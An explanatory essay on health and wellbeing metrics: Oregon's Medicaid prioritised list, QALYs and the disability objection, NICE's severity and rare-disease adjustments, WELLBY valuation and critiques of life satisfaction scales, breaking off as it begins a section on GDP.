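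*Oregon's Medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, by Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, compares the Oregon list with published cost-effectiveness studies. The rank correlation for the 1990 list was −0.08, essentially no relationship. Published studies have errors too, but some relationship should have appeared if the list had ranked treatments by their true cost-effectiveness. The list is therefore weaker evidence about ranking by QALYs than its fame suggests.

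### The rule of rescue

Hadorn thought better data would not have been enough, because of the "rule of rescue", a term the ethicist Albert Jonsen coined in 1986. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes Jonsen's description of people who throw ropes to the drowning and run into burning buildings without stopping to ask whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. Jonsen thought the impulse had great moral significance but could become a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational". In Hadorn's view, any ranking by cost-effectiveness will eventually conflict with this sense of duty.

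Eddy responded by proposing to include this impulse in the score. If people are glad when a stranger's life is saved, analysts could measure that "vicarious utility" with surveys and add it to the patient's own benefit. But people sympathise more with a child whose photograph is in the newspaper than with a prisoner who has the same disease, so a score that included sympathy would favour the child.

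Something similar happened in England in 2005, when health officials in Stoke refused to fund the breast cancer drug Herceptin for a patient. According to *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, they reversed the decision after the health secretary questioned it, and other areas followed. The money had to come from the care of other patients, whom ministers did not know about. When the only difference between two patients is that the public knows one of their names, the intuition that favours the named patient should give way, because a death that a larger screening programme would have prevented is just as bad.

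A harder disagreement remains even when nobody knows the patients' names. Suppose better research showed that a tooth cap is worth only 0.01 QALYs, or about four days of healthy life. Then 3,400 caps would equal one ectopic pregnancy operation. Someone who would still choose the operation thinks that small benefits to many people cannot add up to a life, so no correction to the data will change their mind. But if 3,400 women had to choose in advance, they would choose the caps. Each would then face a 1 in 3,400 chance of dying, and people knowingly run risks not much smaller than that for the convenience of driving. If it's reasonable for each woman to take the risk, it is hard to see why a health plan may not take it on her behalf. A defender of rescue can reply that once one of the women is in the emergency room, what she would have agreed to beforehand is irrelevant.

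### What replaced the formula

DiPrete and Coffman, who were on the commission's staff, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the first list conflicted with every commissioner's judgment. They conclude that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. This isn't quite right, since the formula included both the size and duration of the benefit. The commissioners rejected letting a treatment's low price make up for its small benefit.

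The commission's second list, in May 1991, had 709 entries sorted into 17 categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care, while treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category the commission ordered treatments by expected benefit and then moved entries by hand. OTA calculated that 24% of entries moved at least 100 lines. Cost no longer had much effect on the ranking. Nearly half of the most expensive treatments were in the top 300, and up to a third of the cheapest fell below line 587, where funding was to end.

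The new order was easier to accept but much less useful as a checker. OTA doubted that a different group following the same process would produce the same list. The new list also saved little money. *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, cites research that put the savings at about 2%.

### Six QALYs or ten

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, and the US health department refused it in August 1992. Terdal (2024), an Oregon health advocate, reproduces the department's letter in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. The department said the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's, and so conflicted with the new Americans with Disabilities Act. It cited research showing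 that people without a disability underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. Oregon's survey fitted that pattern for 12 of its 29 items, which respondents who had experienced the condition rated as significantly less bad.

By Oregon's own analysis, replacing the survey's weights with a constant 0.5 would have moved more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places in the ranking. The commission removed the survey, and the federal government approved a revised plan in 1993.

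However, the objection does not depend on a faulty survey. Suppose two people will die without a treatment that costs £240,000 per person, and each would live for ten more years with it. The first would be in full health, and the second has a permanent disability with a health weight of 0.6. Saving the first person gains 1 × 10 = 10 QALYs, and saving the second gains 0.6 × 10 = 6. The cost per QALY is £24,000 for the first and £40,000 for the second, so a health service with a limit of £35,000 per QALY would save only the first.

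In practice NICE appraises a medicine for a group of patients with the same disease, so it would not compare these two. The problem appears when the disease is disabling, because all the patients then have low weights and a drug gets a low score if it prolongs their lives without improving their health. The National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, made this argument against QALYs in 2019 and warned that patients in countries that use QALYs lose access to life-extending medicines.

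The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses whether US drug prices are justified, replied that the council had treated manufacturers' prices as fair and fixed. In the example, the manufacturer could bring the second patient's treatment down to £24,000 per QALY by charging £144,000. That would protect the patient if the manufacturer agreed, but companies would then earn less for adding ten years to a disabled person's life than to anyone else's, and so have less reason to develop drugs that extend disabled people's lives.

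### Double jeopardy

The British philosopher John Harris made the best-known version of the objection in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). He called the problem double jeopardy, because a person first has the bad luck to become disabled and then, because of that, a QALY ranking puts them behind others when they need treatment to stay alive. In his view, the value of a life is its value to the person living it, and someone with a quality weight of 0.6 may want to go on living just as much as someone with a weight of 1.

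Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995) by asking what rule self-interested people would choose if they did not know which patient they would be. In the example, someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect 5 QALYs from a rule that saves the patient in full health, 4 from tossing a coin and 3 from saving the disabled patient. The chance of surviving is one half under all three rules, so a rational chooser would prefer to survive in the better condition.

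The result depends on whose estimate the 0.6 is. If it is the public's, and the disabled patient would not give up even one year of life to be rid of the disability, then by her own judgment her weight is 1 and the calculation ends in a tie. Singer and co-authors' argument works only for conditions that patients themselves consider bad, such as constant severe pain.

Harris still did not accept that a prudent gamble shows what is fair. The same reasoning would favour the patient with the happier marriage, if health services had that information. Trading quality against length of life makes sense when one person is choosing her own treatment, as respondents do in the interviews. But when two people will die without treatment and only one can be treated, the other gets nothing in return for the better average. The case for overriding the QALY score is strongest in such choices.

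Raising every quality weight would not settle the dispute, because extending a disabled person's life would then produce more QALYs but relieving the disability would produce fewer. The UK's new value set has this effect.

### What a 2026 study tested

In September 2026 ISPOR, the health economists' society, announced in *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* that a study in its journal *Value in Health* had found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. In the study, *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) constructed five scenarios in which a treatment affected the health or survival of disabled and non-disabled patients differently, and compared the QALYs each group gained. They also searched a registry of cost-effectiveness analyses for studies of chronic diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis,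 type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, that matched the scenarios.

In 9 of the 11 analyses they found, the disabled patients gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that was better and cheaper than the alternative. This is to be expected when a treatment improves health, because people in worse health have more room to improve. If a drug raises everyone's quality-of-life score to 0.9, a patient who starts at 0.5 gains twice as much as one who starts at 0.7.

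The study is good evidence against the claim that QALYs always count against disabled people. But Ma and colleagues attribute the differences between groups to relative changes in health weight and years of life, which they do not regard as a systematic bias. Harris's complaint is about those same changes. In a choice between 6 QALYs and 10, the calculation contains no error that an empirical study could find, so more analyses of arthritis drugs would not affect his complaint. Comparing QALY gains also does not show whether the weights describe disabled people's lives correctly.

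### What the public wants

Even if QALY weights rest on the public's preferences, most surveys suggest that the public does not want a health service to maximise QALYs, at least not without exceptions. In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked prospective jurors in the United States to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer. The budget could pay for a cheap test for everyone, which would prevent 1,000 deaths, or a better test for half the population, which would prevent 1,100. The cheap test was chosen by 56%, who accepted 100 more deaths for the sake of equal access.

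*Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines* reports a survey of 3,080 adults in Australia, who were less concerned about maximising the population's health than about providing for patients who are expensive to treat. Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes surveyed 4,118 British adults in 2013 and found support for giving priority to severe diseases, but not to rare ones or to patients near the end of life.

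People do not always recognise what their principles imply, though. Before the first list came out, about 1,000 Oregonians attended 47 public meetings on health priorities. According to OTA, they said that services that benefit many people should come before those that benefit few, and that prolonging life is worth less if it sacrifices quality. Both principles count in favour of the tooth caps. Attendees were not typical, since 69% worked in health care, but people's principles often conflict with their verdicts on particular cases. A survey can record either, but someone still has to choose which to revise.

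### Three repairs

NICE has made two changes to its scoring that move it closer to these intuitions, and ICER uses a third. Each deals with a real complaint but gives up some of the consistency that made QALYs attractive.

After disputes like the one over Herceptin, NICE introduced a premium for end-of-life treatments in 2009 and replaced it with severity weights in 2022. It now estimates how many QALYs patients will lose to their illness under current care. If they will lose at least 12, or at least 85% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, NICE multiplies the gains from a new treatment by 1.2. The multiplier rises to 1.7 if they will lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95%. The higher multiplier in effect raises the top of NICE's standard cost-effectiveness range from £35,000 to £59,500 per ordinary QALY.

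Because the weight jumps at the cutoffs, a tiny difference in an estimate can decide the outcome. If a medicine costs £55,000 per QALY, a weight of 1.7 reduces that to about £32,400 and a weight of 1.2 to about £45,800, so the medicine passes if patients lose 18.1 QALYs and fails if they lose 17.9. When analysts applied the new UK value set to 57 past decisions, the weight fell from 1.7 to 1.2 in 2 of them.

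The percentage test also produces odd comparisons. A 90-year-old who loses 1.9 of 2 remaining QALYs gets the highest weight, while a 30-year-old who loses 11 of 40 gets no extra weight. NICE applies the multiplier to the patients who gain from a new medicine, but not to the patients elsewhere in the NHS who lose services to pay for it, some of whom are just as ill.

For treatments for very rare diseases, NICE uses a limit of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, up to ten times its usual figure. It argues that companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence when there are so few patients. That argument about incentives may be sound, but the higher limit is hard to defend as a measure of welfare. Two children can suffer equally and gain equally from treatment, yet the NHS may pay far more to treat one of them because that child's disease is rarer. At the upper limit, the money spent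 on one QALY for a patient with a very rare disease would buy more than eight at £35,000 each.

The **equal-value life year** counts an added year of life the same for everyone, whatever their health. ICER reports it alongside QALYs (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Tuft's Joshua Cohen Talks About Quality-Adjusted Life Years*). In the simplest version, each added year counts as 1, so saving either patient in the earlier example scores 10 and the disability objection no longer applies.

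The drawback is that health during the added years no longer affects the score. A drug that adds ten years in severe pain scores the same as one that adds ten comfortable years, though a patient with a disabling disease would surely want them to score differently. The total score also depends on how the benefits are divided among drugs. Suppose one drug extends life by ten years at a weight of 0.6, for a score of 10. A second drug, taken with the first, raises the weight in those years from 0.6 to 1. Because the first drug already keeps the patient alive in those years, the improvement counts and adds 4. Together the two drugs score 14, but a single drug that did both jobs would score 10, so a company could raise its score by splitting one medicine into two.

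QALYs avoid this because the value of extending a disabled person's life by a year and the value of curing the disability for that year always add up to 1 (here, 0.6 plus 0.4). The equal-value measure deliberately drops this constraint, so that valuing one kind of treatment more doesn't require valuing the other less.

### What US law forbids

American lawmakers have mostly sided with the disability objection. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide what it covers or pays. The 2022 law that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices also bars officials from using evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. AAKP,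 a kidney patients' association, quotes this provision in a letter on discrimination in health insurance.

In 2024 the US health department issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, a disability rights law that applies to organisations receiving federal money. The rule forbids them to deny or limit care using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. PIPC (2023), an advocacy coalition, had asked for the rule to cover measures of improvement in quality of life as well. The narrower rule targets the 6-against-10 comparison that Harris objects to, but still allows QALYs to be used to compare two treatments for pain.

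None of these measures bans QALYs altogether. Researchers still calculate them, and ICER still publishes them. The House of Representatives passed a wider ban for federal health programmes in February 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

Oregon has kept its list for more than three decades. Since 2008 it has ranked treatments with a points system that includes suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of the patients. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that from January 1, 2027 the state may no longer refuse coverage because of a treatment's place on the list. This is because the federal government is withdrawing the exemption from ordinary Medicaid rules that made the list possible, which has nothing to do with QALYs. The state can still use the list as guidance on which treatments are medically necessary, according to federal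 replies to Sandoe (2025), Oregon's Medicaid director, in *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups*.

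## Life satisfaction scores and what they assume

Much of the dispute about QALYs concerns people rating health states they have never experienced, whereas in life satisfaction surveys people rate their own lives. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and respondents answer with a whole number from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), the office added this question to a large national survey in April 2011, along with questions about how worthwhile people find what they do and how happy and anxious they felt the day before.

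Economists use the answers in decisions by counting wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs). One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction for one person for one year. The UK Treasury values it at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. Suppose a befriending scheme raises the satisfaction of 500 lonely pensioners by 0.3 points for two years. The scheme produces 500 × 0.3 × 2 = 300 WELLBYs, worth £3.9 million. If it costs £3.5 million, it is worth funding at the central value but not at £10,000 per WELLBY, which makes the benefit £3 million.

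The calculation treats a rise from 3 to 4 as equal to a rise from 8 to 9, and one pensioner's point as equal to another's. It also assumes that the survey's design doesn't affect the answers, and that people who report a high score are doing well.

### Where the £13,000 comes from

Two government economists, MacLennan and Stead (2021), in *Wellbeing discussion paper*, derived the value in two ways and took the midpoint. The lower figure comes from the QALY. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,158 in 2019 prices, based on what people say they would pay to reduce risks to their lives and health. People with no health problems give an average satisfaction score of about 8. The other end of the QALY scale is being dead, so MacLennan and Stead also needed the neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither good nor bad for a person. A small UK study put it at about 2. They chose 1, because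 far more people report a score of 2 or lower than take their own lives. One QALY then corresponds to 8 − 1 = 7 points for a year:

$$\frac{£70{,}158}{8-1} \approx £10{,}000 \text{ per WELLBY}$$

The higher figure comes from the effect of income on satisfaction. An extra £1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so economists usually assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. If $M$ is income and $\beta$ is the strength of the effect, a small rise in income adds $\beta/M$ points per pound, and one point is therefore worth $M/\beta$ pounds. An experiment in which 282 people each made ten choices gave a $\beta$ of 1.25 on a satisfaction scale from 1 to 7, which the paper converts to 1.96 on the 0 to 10 scale. With average earnings of £30,673,

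$$\frac{M}{\beta} = \frac{£30{,}673}{1.96} \approx £15{,}600 \text{ per WELLBY}$$

which the paper rounds up to £16,000. The conversion multiplies by 11/7, the ratio of the numbers of possible answers. But a scale from 1 to 7 has six steps and a scale from 0 to 10 has ten, so 10/6 seems the better factor. It would give about £14,700.

Choosing different evidence changes the result much more than that correction does. A study of Swedish lottery winners found that large wins raised satisfaction only slightly, with a $\beta$ of 0.35 to 0.50. The less money adds to satisfaction, the more it takes to match a one-point gain, so a $\beta$ of 0.35 makes a point worth about £80,000, more than the Treasury's value for a whole QALY. MacLennan and Stead had good reasons to be wary of lottery evidence, since a large windfall differs from the small payments and losses that most policies involve. A separate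 study of noticeable losses of income also supports a value of about £10,000. But they also judged estimates by whether they were consistent with values the government already used, and rejected some partly because they were not. The £13,000 is therefore not independent evidence that the Treasury values health correctly.

The value of a WELLBY also depends on the QALY value used to derive it. Dividing NICE's current range of £25,000 to £35,000 by seven would make a WELLBY worth only £3,600 to £5,000. The Treasury's QALY value reflects what people would pay for health, whereas NICE's reflects what the health service will pay. Still, the befriending scheme would fail at any value below about £11,700 per WELLBY.

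The Treasury has not revised its £13,000 value for a WELLBY since 2021. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its main guide to judging public spending, endorses WELLBYs and refers readers to the older guidance for their value. In June 2026 an MP asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. Her answer, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), did not commit to updating it.

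### The case for asking people about their own lives

Life satisfaction scores draw on what people know about their own lives, which a stranger in a time trade-off interview can only imagine. If a woman who uses a wheelchair rates her life 8, it counts as 8, whatever other people think of using a wheelchair. This answers the complaint that outsiders misjudge disability, but not John Harris's complaint about whose life to save. With a neutral point of 1, ten more years are worth 70 WELLBYs for someone at 8 but only 40 for someone at 5, so maximizing WELLBYs would give less satisfied people lower priority for life-saving treatment.

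Satisfaction scores also cover problems that a health questionnaire picks up only indirectly, if at all. MacLennan and Stead mention loneliness, community relations and trust, which matter to people but often have no agreed money value. The 2026 Green Book cites unemployment, which lowers satisfaction by more than the loss of income can explain.

Another advantage is that interviewers don't ask about the policy. Asking residents what they would pay for a new park makes the park seem important, and people are often wrong about how a change will affect them. With satisfaction data, analysts can compare the scores of people who live near a park with those of similar people who don't. But the two groups may differ in other ways. Some early studies valued a cinema visit at about £50, far more than most people pay for a ticket. One likely reason is that people who are already content go out more.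 MacLennan and Stead therefore want analysts to use only estimates from studies that can separate cause from correlation, such as randomised trials.

Scores also predict behaviour. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) cites research in which people's satisfaction with parts of their lives, such as a job or home, predicted whether they later left them. The relationship was close to linear, so each point made about the same difference. Each rating covered only one part of life, but people who can rate their jobs meaningfully can probably do the same for their lives as a whole.

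### Reversing a ranking by stretching the scale

Suppose the two residents of village A rate their lives 5 and 9, and the two residents of village B rate theirs 6 and 7. Village A has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But suppose also that the step from 5 to 6 represents three times as large a difference in satisfaction as every other step, perhaps because people use 5 as the boundary between a bad life and a good one. If 5 keeps its value and every other step counts as 1, then 6 becomes 8, 7 becomes 9 and 9 becomes 11. Village A then averages 8 and village B averages 8.5, so the ranking reverses even though everyone's answers are the same.

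Unequal steps between scores can't reverse every comparison. If village B's scores had been 4 and 7, village A would stay ahead however unequal the steps were, because its lower score is above village B's lower score and its higher score is above village B's higher score.

Two economists, Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that even a comparison like this one is unsafe, because each answer covers a range of feelings. Their example uses a happiness question with three possible answers:

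| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Group B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group B can be happier on average even though group A has more people in the top category and no more in the bottom one. Suppose that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, with the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1. To fit the data, group A's curve must have 55% of people below 0 and 80% below 1, which gives a mean of −0.18 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. Group B's curve must have 55% below 0 and 85% below 1, which gives a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. Group B's mean is higher because group A's larger share of very happy people requires a wider curve, which also implies that its unhappy members are more miserable.

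Bond and Lang prove that nearly every ranking of group averages has this weakness. Let the two groups' curves have the same general shape, with centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ and spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$. The proportions of people below a given level of happiness are then equal at

$$u^* = \frac{m_2 s_1 - m_1 s_2}{s_1 - s_2}$$

Unless the two groups' spreads are exactly equal, which almost never happens, there is a point $u^*$ where the first group does better on one side and the second group does better on the other. Stretching the scale far enough on one side of $u^*$ reverses the order of the two groups' averages, and the stretched scale fits the survey answers just as well.

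*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* re-examines nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None of them holds without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. Economists often use a statistical method called ordered probit to avoid assuming equal steps between points on the scale, but Fabian and colleagues (2024) show that its usual form implies equal steps anyway when reported satisfaction follows a bell curve.

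### How unequal are the steps?

The theorem allows any amount of stretching, even a scale on which the step from 9 to 10 covers almost all of human happiness and the other nine steps almost none. Nobody seems to use the scale like that, so the replies to Bond and Lang focus on how much stretching a reversal needs and whether people use the scale that unevenly.

In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, Kaiser and Vendrik give a test for whether any relabelling of the answers can reverse a result. An analyst splits the scale at each possible point and checks how, say, losing a job changes the share of people above the split. If job loss lowers that share at every split, no relabelling can make it look beneficial. The test doesn't address the worry that people who give the same answer may feel differently. To check whether these differences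 affect results, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people for both a whole number and a finer rating, and got nearly identical results from the two.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then measured how people use the scale. In April 2026 they showed 1,127 people in the UK and the United States a line with a slider for each score from 0 to 10. Respondents spaced the sliders to match what they had meant by the scores when they rated their own lives. The sliders started in random positions so that respondents could not accept equal gaps by default, and an earlier exercise tested whether they understood the task.

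The study summarises each person's answers in one number:

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation of the gaps}}$$

$C$ is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. It averaged 0.17 among people who passed the checks, and about 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods gave broadly similar results. For example, $C$ was about 0.14 when the researchers asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their actual heights.

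In the village example, one gap covers 3/12 of the scale and the other nine cover 1/12 each. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.05, and the largest possible value for ten gaps is 0.3, so $C$ is 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. Ordinary people's use of the scale is therefore uneven enough to reverse a small difference between two overlapping groups.

To see how often this could affect real research, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 economics papers containing 28,522 estimates. They could reverse the direction of about 60% of the estimates with no limit on the stretching, and about 25% within the range of unevenness they had measured. Most of these estimates were for background variables that the original papers never discussed, and many were already close to zero. Among the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level, almost none changed direction under plausible stretching.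 This is a strong reply to Bond and Lang on whether something raises or lowers satisfaction.

The sizes of effects are much less secure. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effects of unemployment and household income in nine studies. If the steps between scores are equal, becoming unemployed lowers satisfaction by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, and a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income raises it by 0.16. The ratio of those averages is about −2.4, which makes unemployment as bad as losing about 91% of household income. But under mild stretching of the scale, the average ratio across the studies could lie anywhere from zero to −10. A ratio of zero would mean that unemployment does no harm beyond the lost income, while −10 would make it as bad as losing 99.995% of one's income, which is absurd. The 2026 version replaces the experiment used to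 define "mild" but still finds that trade-offs vary substantially.

WELLBYs depend on the sizes of effects. If unequal steps mean that the befriending scheme adds 0.2 points rather than 0.3, its benefit falls from £3.9 million to £2.6 million, well below its cost. Analysts cannot simply correct for the unevenness, because the methods in the 2025 version gave different answers about which steps are larger. Satisfaction scores are therefore better evidence that befriending helps lonely people than that it helps them more than spending the same money on job training.

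### One person's 7 and another's

Even if everyone used equal steps, one person's 7 might be another person's 8. A simple model separates two kinds of difference. If $s_i$ is person $i$'s satisfaction on a common scale and $r_i$ is the number they report, then

$$r_i = a_i + b_i s_i$$

$a_i$ is higher for people who tend to give high numbers, and $b_i$ is higher for people who use more of the scale. Comparing one person's answers at two times removes $a_i$, because it is the same in both, but doesn't remove $b_i$. If two people's satisfaction rises equally but one uses half as much of the scale, that person will report half the gain.

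Researchers first tried to correct for differences in how respondents use the life satisfaction scale with vignettes. Respondents rate a fictional person's life as well as their own, and researchers attribute differences in the fictional person's ratings to scale use. But respondents fill in the missing details differently. Someone who has been lonely may think a fictional widow's life is worse because they understand it better, in which case the correction would remove a real difference of opinion.

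Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, added questions unrelated to respondents' lives, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circle, so a person who gives higher numbers than others across many such questions probably gives higher numbers in general. In the main sample of 3,358 online workers, people who rated the pictures and vignettes highly also tended to rate their own lives highly, and scale use varied with demographic characteristics. Scale use was also fairly persistent, with about half of the variation in $a_i$ and nearly 90% of the variation in $b_i$ remaining when people answered again about seven weeks later.

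The correction made little difference to which groups reported more life satisfaction, but it changed several results for anxiety. It mattered most for inequality, where the measured variation in wellbeing between people fell by more than half after Benjamin and colleagues removed differences in scale use and random errors in answers. A government that used uncorrected scores to find the most dissatisfied people would partly be finding people who tend to give low numbers.

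The correction is incomplete because only about three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all kinds of question. For example, someone may rate lives more harshly than most people do but rate circles much as others do. In The Unjournal's evaluation of the paper, Caspar Kaiser calls the method a major innovation but asks for more diverse and reliable samples.

Some people also use only a few of the numbers on the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that this habit varies with education and, less strongly, with income, and that it has led researchers to underestimate how much income raises satisfaction. Because one point is worth $M/\beta$, an estimate of $\beta$ that is too low makes the money value of every other benefit too high. If the true $\beta$ were 0.4 rather than 0.2, the value of a point would halve.

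These problems are least serious in a randomised trial, where chance should give both groups a similar mix of harsh and generous raters. They are more serious when analysts compare people who differ in many ways, such as residents of poor and rich regions. A trial can still mislead if the treatment changes how people use the scale. For example, a course that teaches gratitude might raise people's scores without making their lives feel any better.

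### The question that came before

The answer to a satisfaction question can also depend on what the interviewer has just asked. During the financial crisis of 2008, the US polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans a day to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. In some interviews, questions about politics came first. In *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012), the economist Angus Deaton reports that those questions lowered people's answers by more than the worst of the crisis did. Thinking about the state of the country apparently made people gloomier about their own lives.

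Even a severe recession has a small effect on a country's average life satisfaction score. If losing a job lowers a person's score by one point, and another 5% of the population lose their jobs, the average falls by only 0.05 points. A change in the questionnaire can easily hide a drop this small because it affects everyone who answers.

Placing a question about the respondent's personal life between the politics questions and the ladder removed most of the effect, but Gallup could only fix the problem because someone had noticed it. Keeping the questionnaire the same also helps, since the same bias then applies every year and, in a trial, to both groups. The risk is greatest when analysts combine results from surveys with different questions. If one survey measured the befriending scheme and another job training, a 0.3-point difference in scores could come entirely from the questionnaires.

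### Getting used to a bad life

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people who have been poor or mistreated for a long time may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. Their scores may then be high even though they are hungry, ill or under someone else's control. Better surveys can't remove this objection. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a health survey from 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, who were a particularly deprived group in that society. The survey covered health rather than satisfaction, but it shows how much people's sense of what is normal can affect their answers.

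One defence is that people don't get used to everything. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi followed Germans over nearly three decades in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016). When people fell into poverty, their satisfaction dropped and showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor. MacLennan and Stead report that people in very bad health score about 5 on average, compared with more than 8 for people in very good health. If everyone adapted fully, this gap would not exist. However, the Germans who fell into poverty could compare it with what they had before, and Sen was most worried about people who had never known anything better.

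When scores recover after a misfortune, people may really feel better, or they may have changed what they mean by a 7. Someone who becomes disabled might say 7 again because they now compare themselves with other disabled people. Benjamin and colleagues point out that researchers could mistake this for adaptation. A comment on the forum discussion *Shifts in subjective well-being scales* describes a test of this by the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik. They used a German survey in which people chose, from nine pictures of rising, falling or steady lines, the one that best matched how their satisfaction had changed over the years. The pictures largely agreed with the scores people had given at the time. If people had kept changing the meaning of the numbers, the pictures and scores should have differed. Their agreement is good evidence that large changes in meaning are uncommon,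 though people may partly reconstruct the past from how they feel now.

If people in bad conditions really feel content, the disagreement is about what makes a life go well. A hedonist would say that a contented person living in poverty is doing well in the respect that matters, and that it is patronising to overrule her. An objective-list theorist would say that she still lacks health, education and freedom, so the score may measure her feelings accurately but leave out what is wrong with her situation. The hedonist's reply is strongest when someone has come to terms with a loss that nobody can reverse. It is weaker when others could improve her situation cheaply and her low expectations are the only reason the improvement would score badly. Suppose a school would raise satisfaction by 1 point among girls who already expected an education and by 0.2 among girls who had never expected one.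 Maximising WELLBYs would favour building it for the first group, which seems clearly wrong.

### What people choose besides satisfaction

If life satisfaction included everything people want, they would always choose the option they expected to make them most satisfied. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues note in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (2023) that economists use wellbeing surveys to learn about preferences when they have no data on choices. Several earlier studies by Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and others test whether people choose the option they expect to satisfy them most.

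*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), co-written by Alex Rees-Jones, asked people to compare pairs of options. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six hours of sleep. Respondents said which option would give them greater wellbeing and which they would choose. The two answers matched 83% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between situations. When the answers differed, people's choices also reflected their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status.

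These were imaginary choices, but the same four researchers also studied real ones. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) surveyed 561 US medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. The students also predicted how satisfied and how happy they would be in each programme, and rated features such as its prestige. The trade-offs between features implied by their rankings differed substantially from those implied by their predicted wellbeing. Predicted life satisfaction came closer to their choices than predicted happiness did, which supports using satisfaction when an analyst has to use a single question.

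A third study, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), written with Nichole Szembrot, asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between combinations of improvements in their lives. The things they valued most included happiness and life satisfaction, but also health, security, freedom, their family's wellbeing and living by their values. If satisfaction summed up all of these, people would have had little reason to give the others extra weight.

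There are several ways to defend satisfaction against these results. Predictions of satisfaction are imprecise, so a factor such as sense of purpose may seem to matter in its own right only because it captures satisfaction that the prediction missed. People also make mistakes. A student may choose a prestigious hospital, end up less satisfied there, as predicted, and regret the choice. A parent who gives up some satisfaction for the sake of her children isn't a problem for a government that adds up everyone's WELLBYs, because it counts the children's satisfaction too.

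These replies don't cover every case. Someone may take a job abroad because she believes in the work, while correctly expecting to be less satisfied there. Her reason need not be any particular person's satisfaction. If advice is scored by her own life satisfaction, the highest-scoring advice is to stay at home. Defending that advice requires arguing that she is wrong to care more about the work than about her own satisfaction, and a life satisfaction survey can't settle that.

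## GDP as a measure of how well people live

GDP values goods and services at what buyers pay for them, whatever their reasons for buying, so unlike a life satisfaction score, it doesn't depend on whether people's choices make them more satisfied. It also comes out every quarter in most large economies, which makes it the easiest of the three metrics to look up.

### Prices as weights

Statisticians multiply the quantity $q_j$ of each final good or service by its price $p_j$ and add up the results:

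$$\text{GDP} = \sum_j p_j q_j$$

"Final" means a loaf of bread counts but the flour the baker bought does not, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. To measure growth, statisticians remove the effect of inflation. They usually value services that nobody sells, such as state schooling, at what they cost to provide.

GDP weights each product by its price, much as a value set weights each health problem. The argument for using prices is that they reflect what products are worth to the people who buy them. If a coffee costs £3 and a cinema ticket £12, someone who buys both could have had four more coffees instead of her last ticket, so that ticket is presumably worth about four coffees to her. Other customers face the same prices, so the same ratio should hold for them, and it can be found without interviewing anyone.

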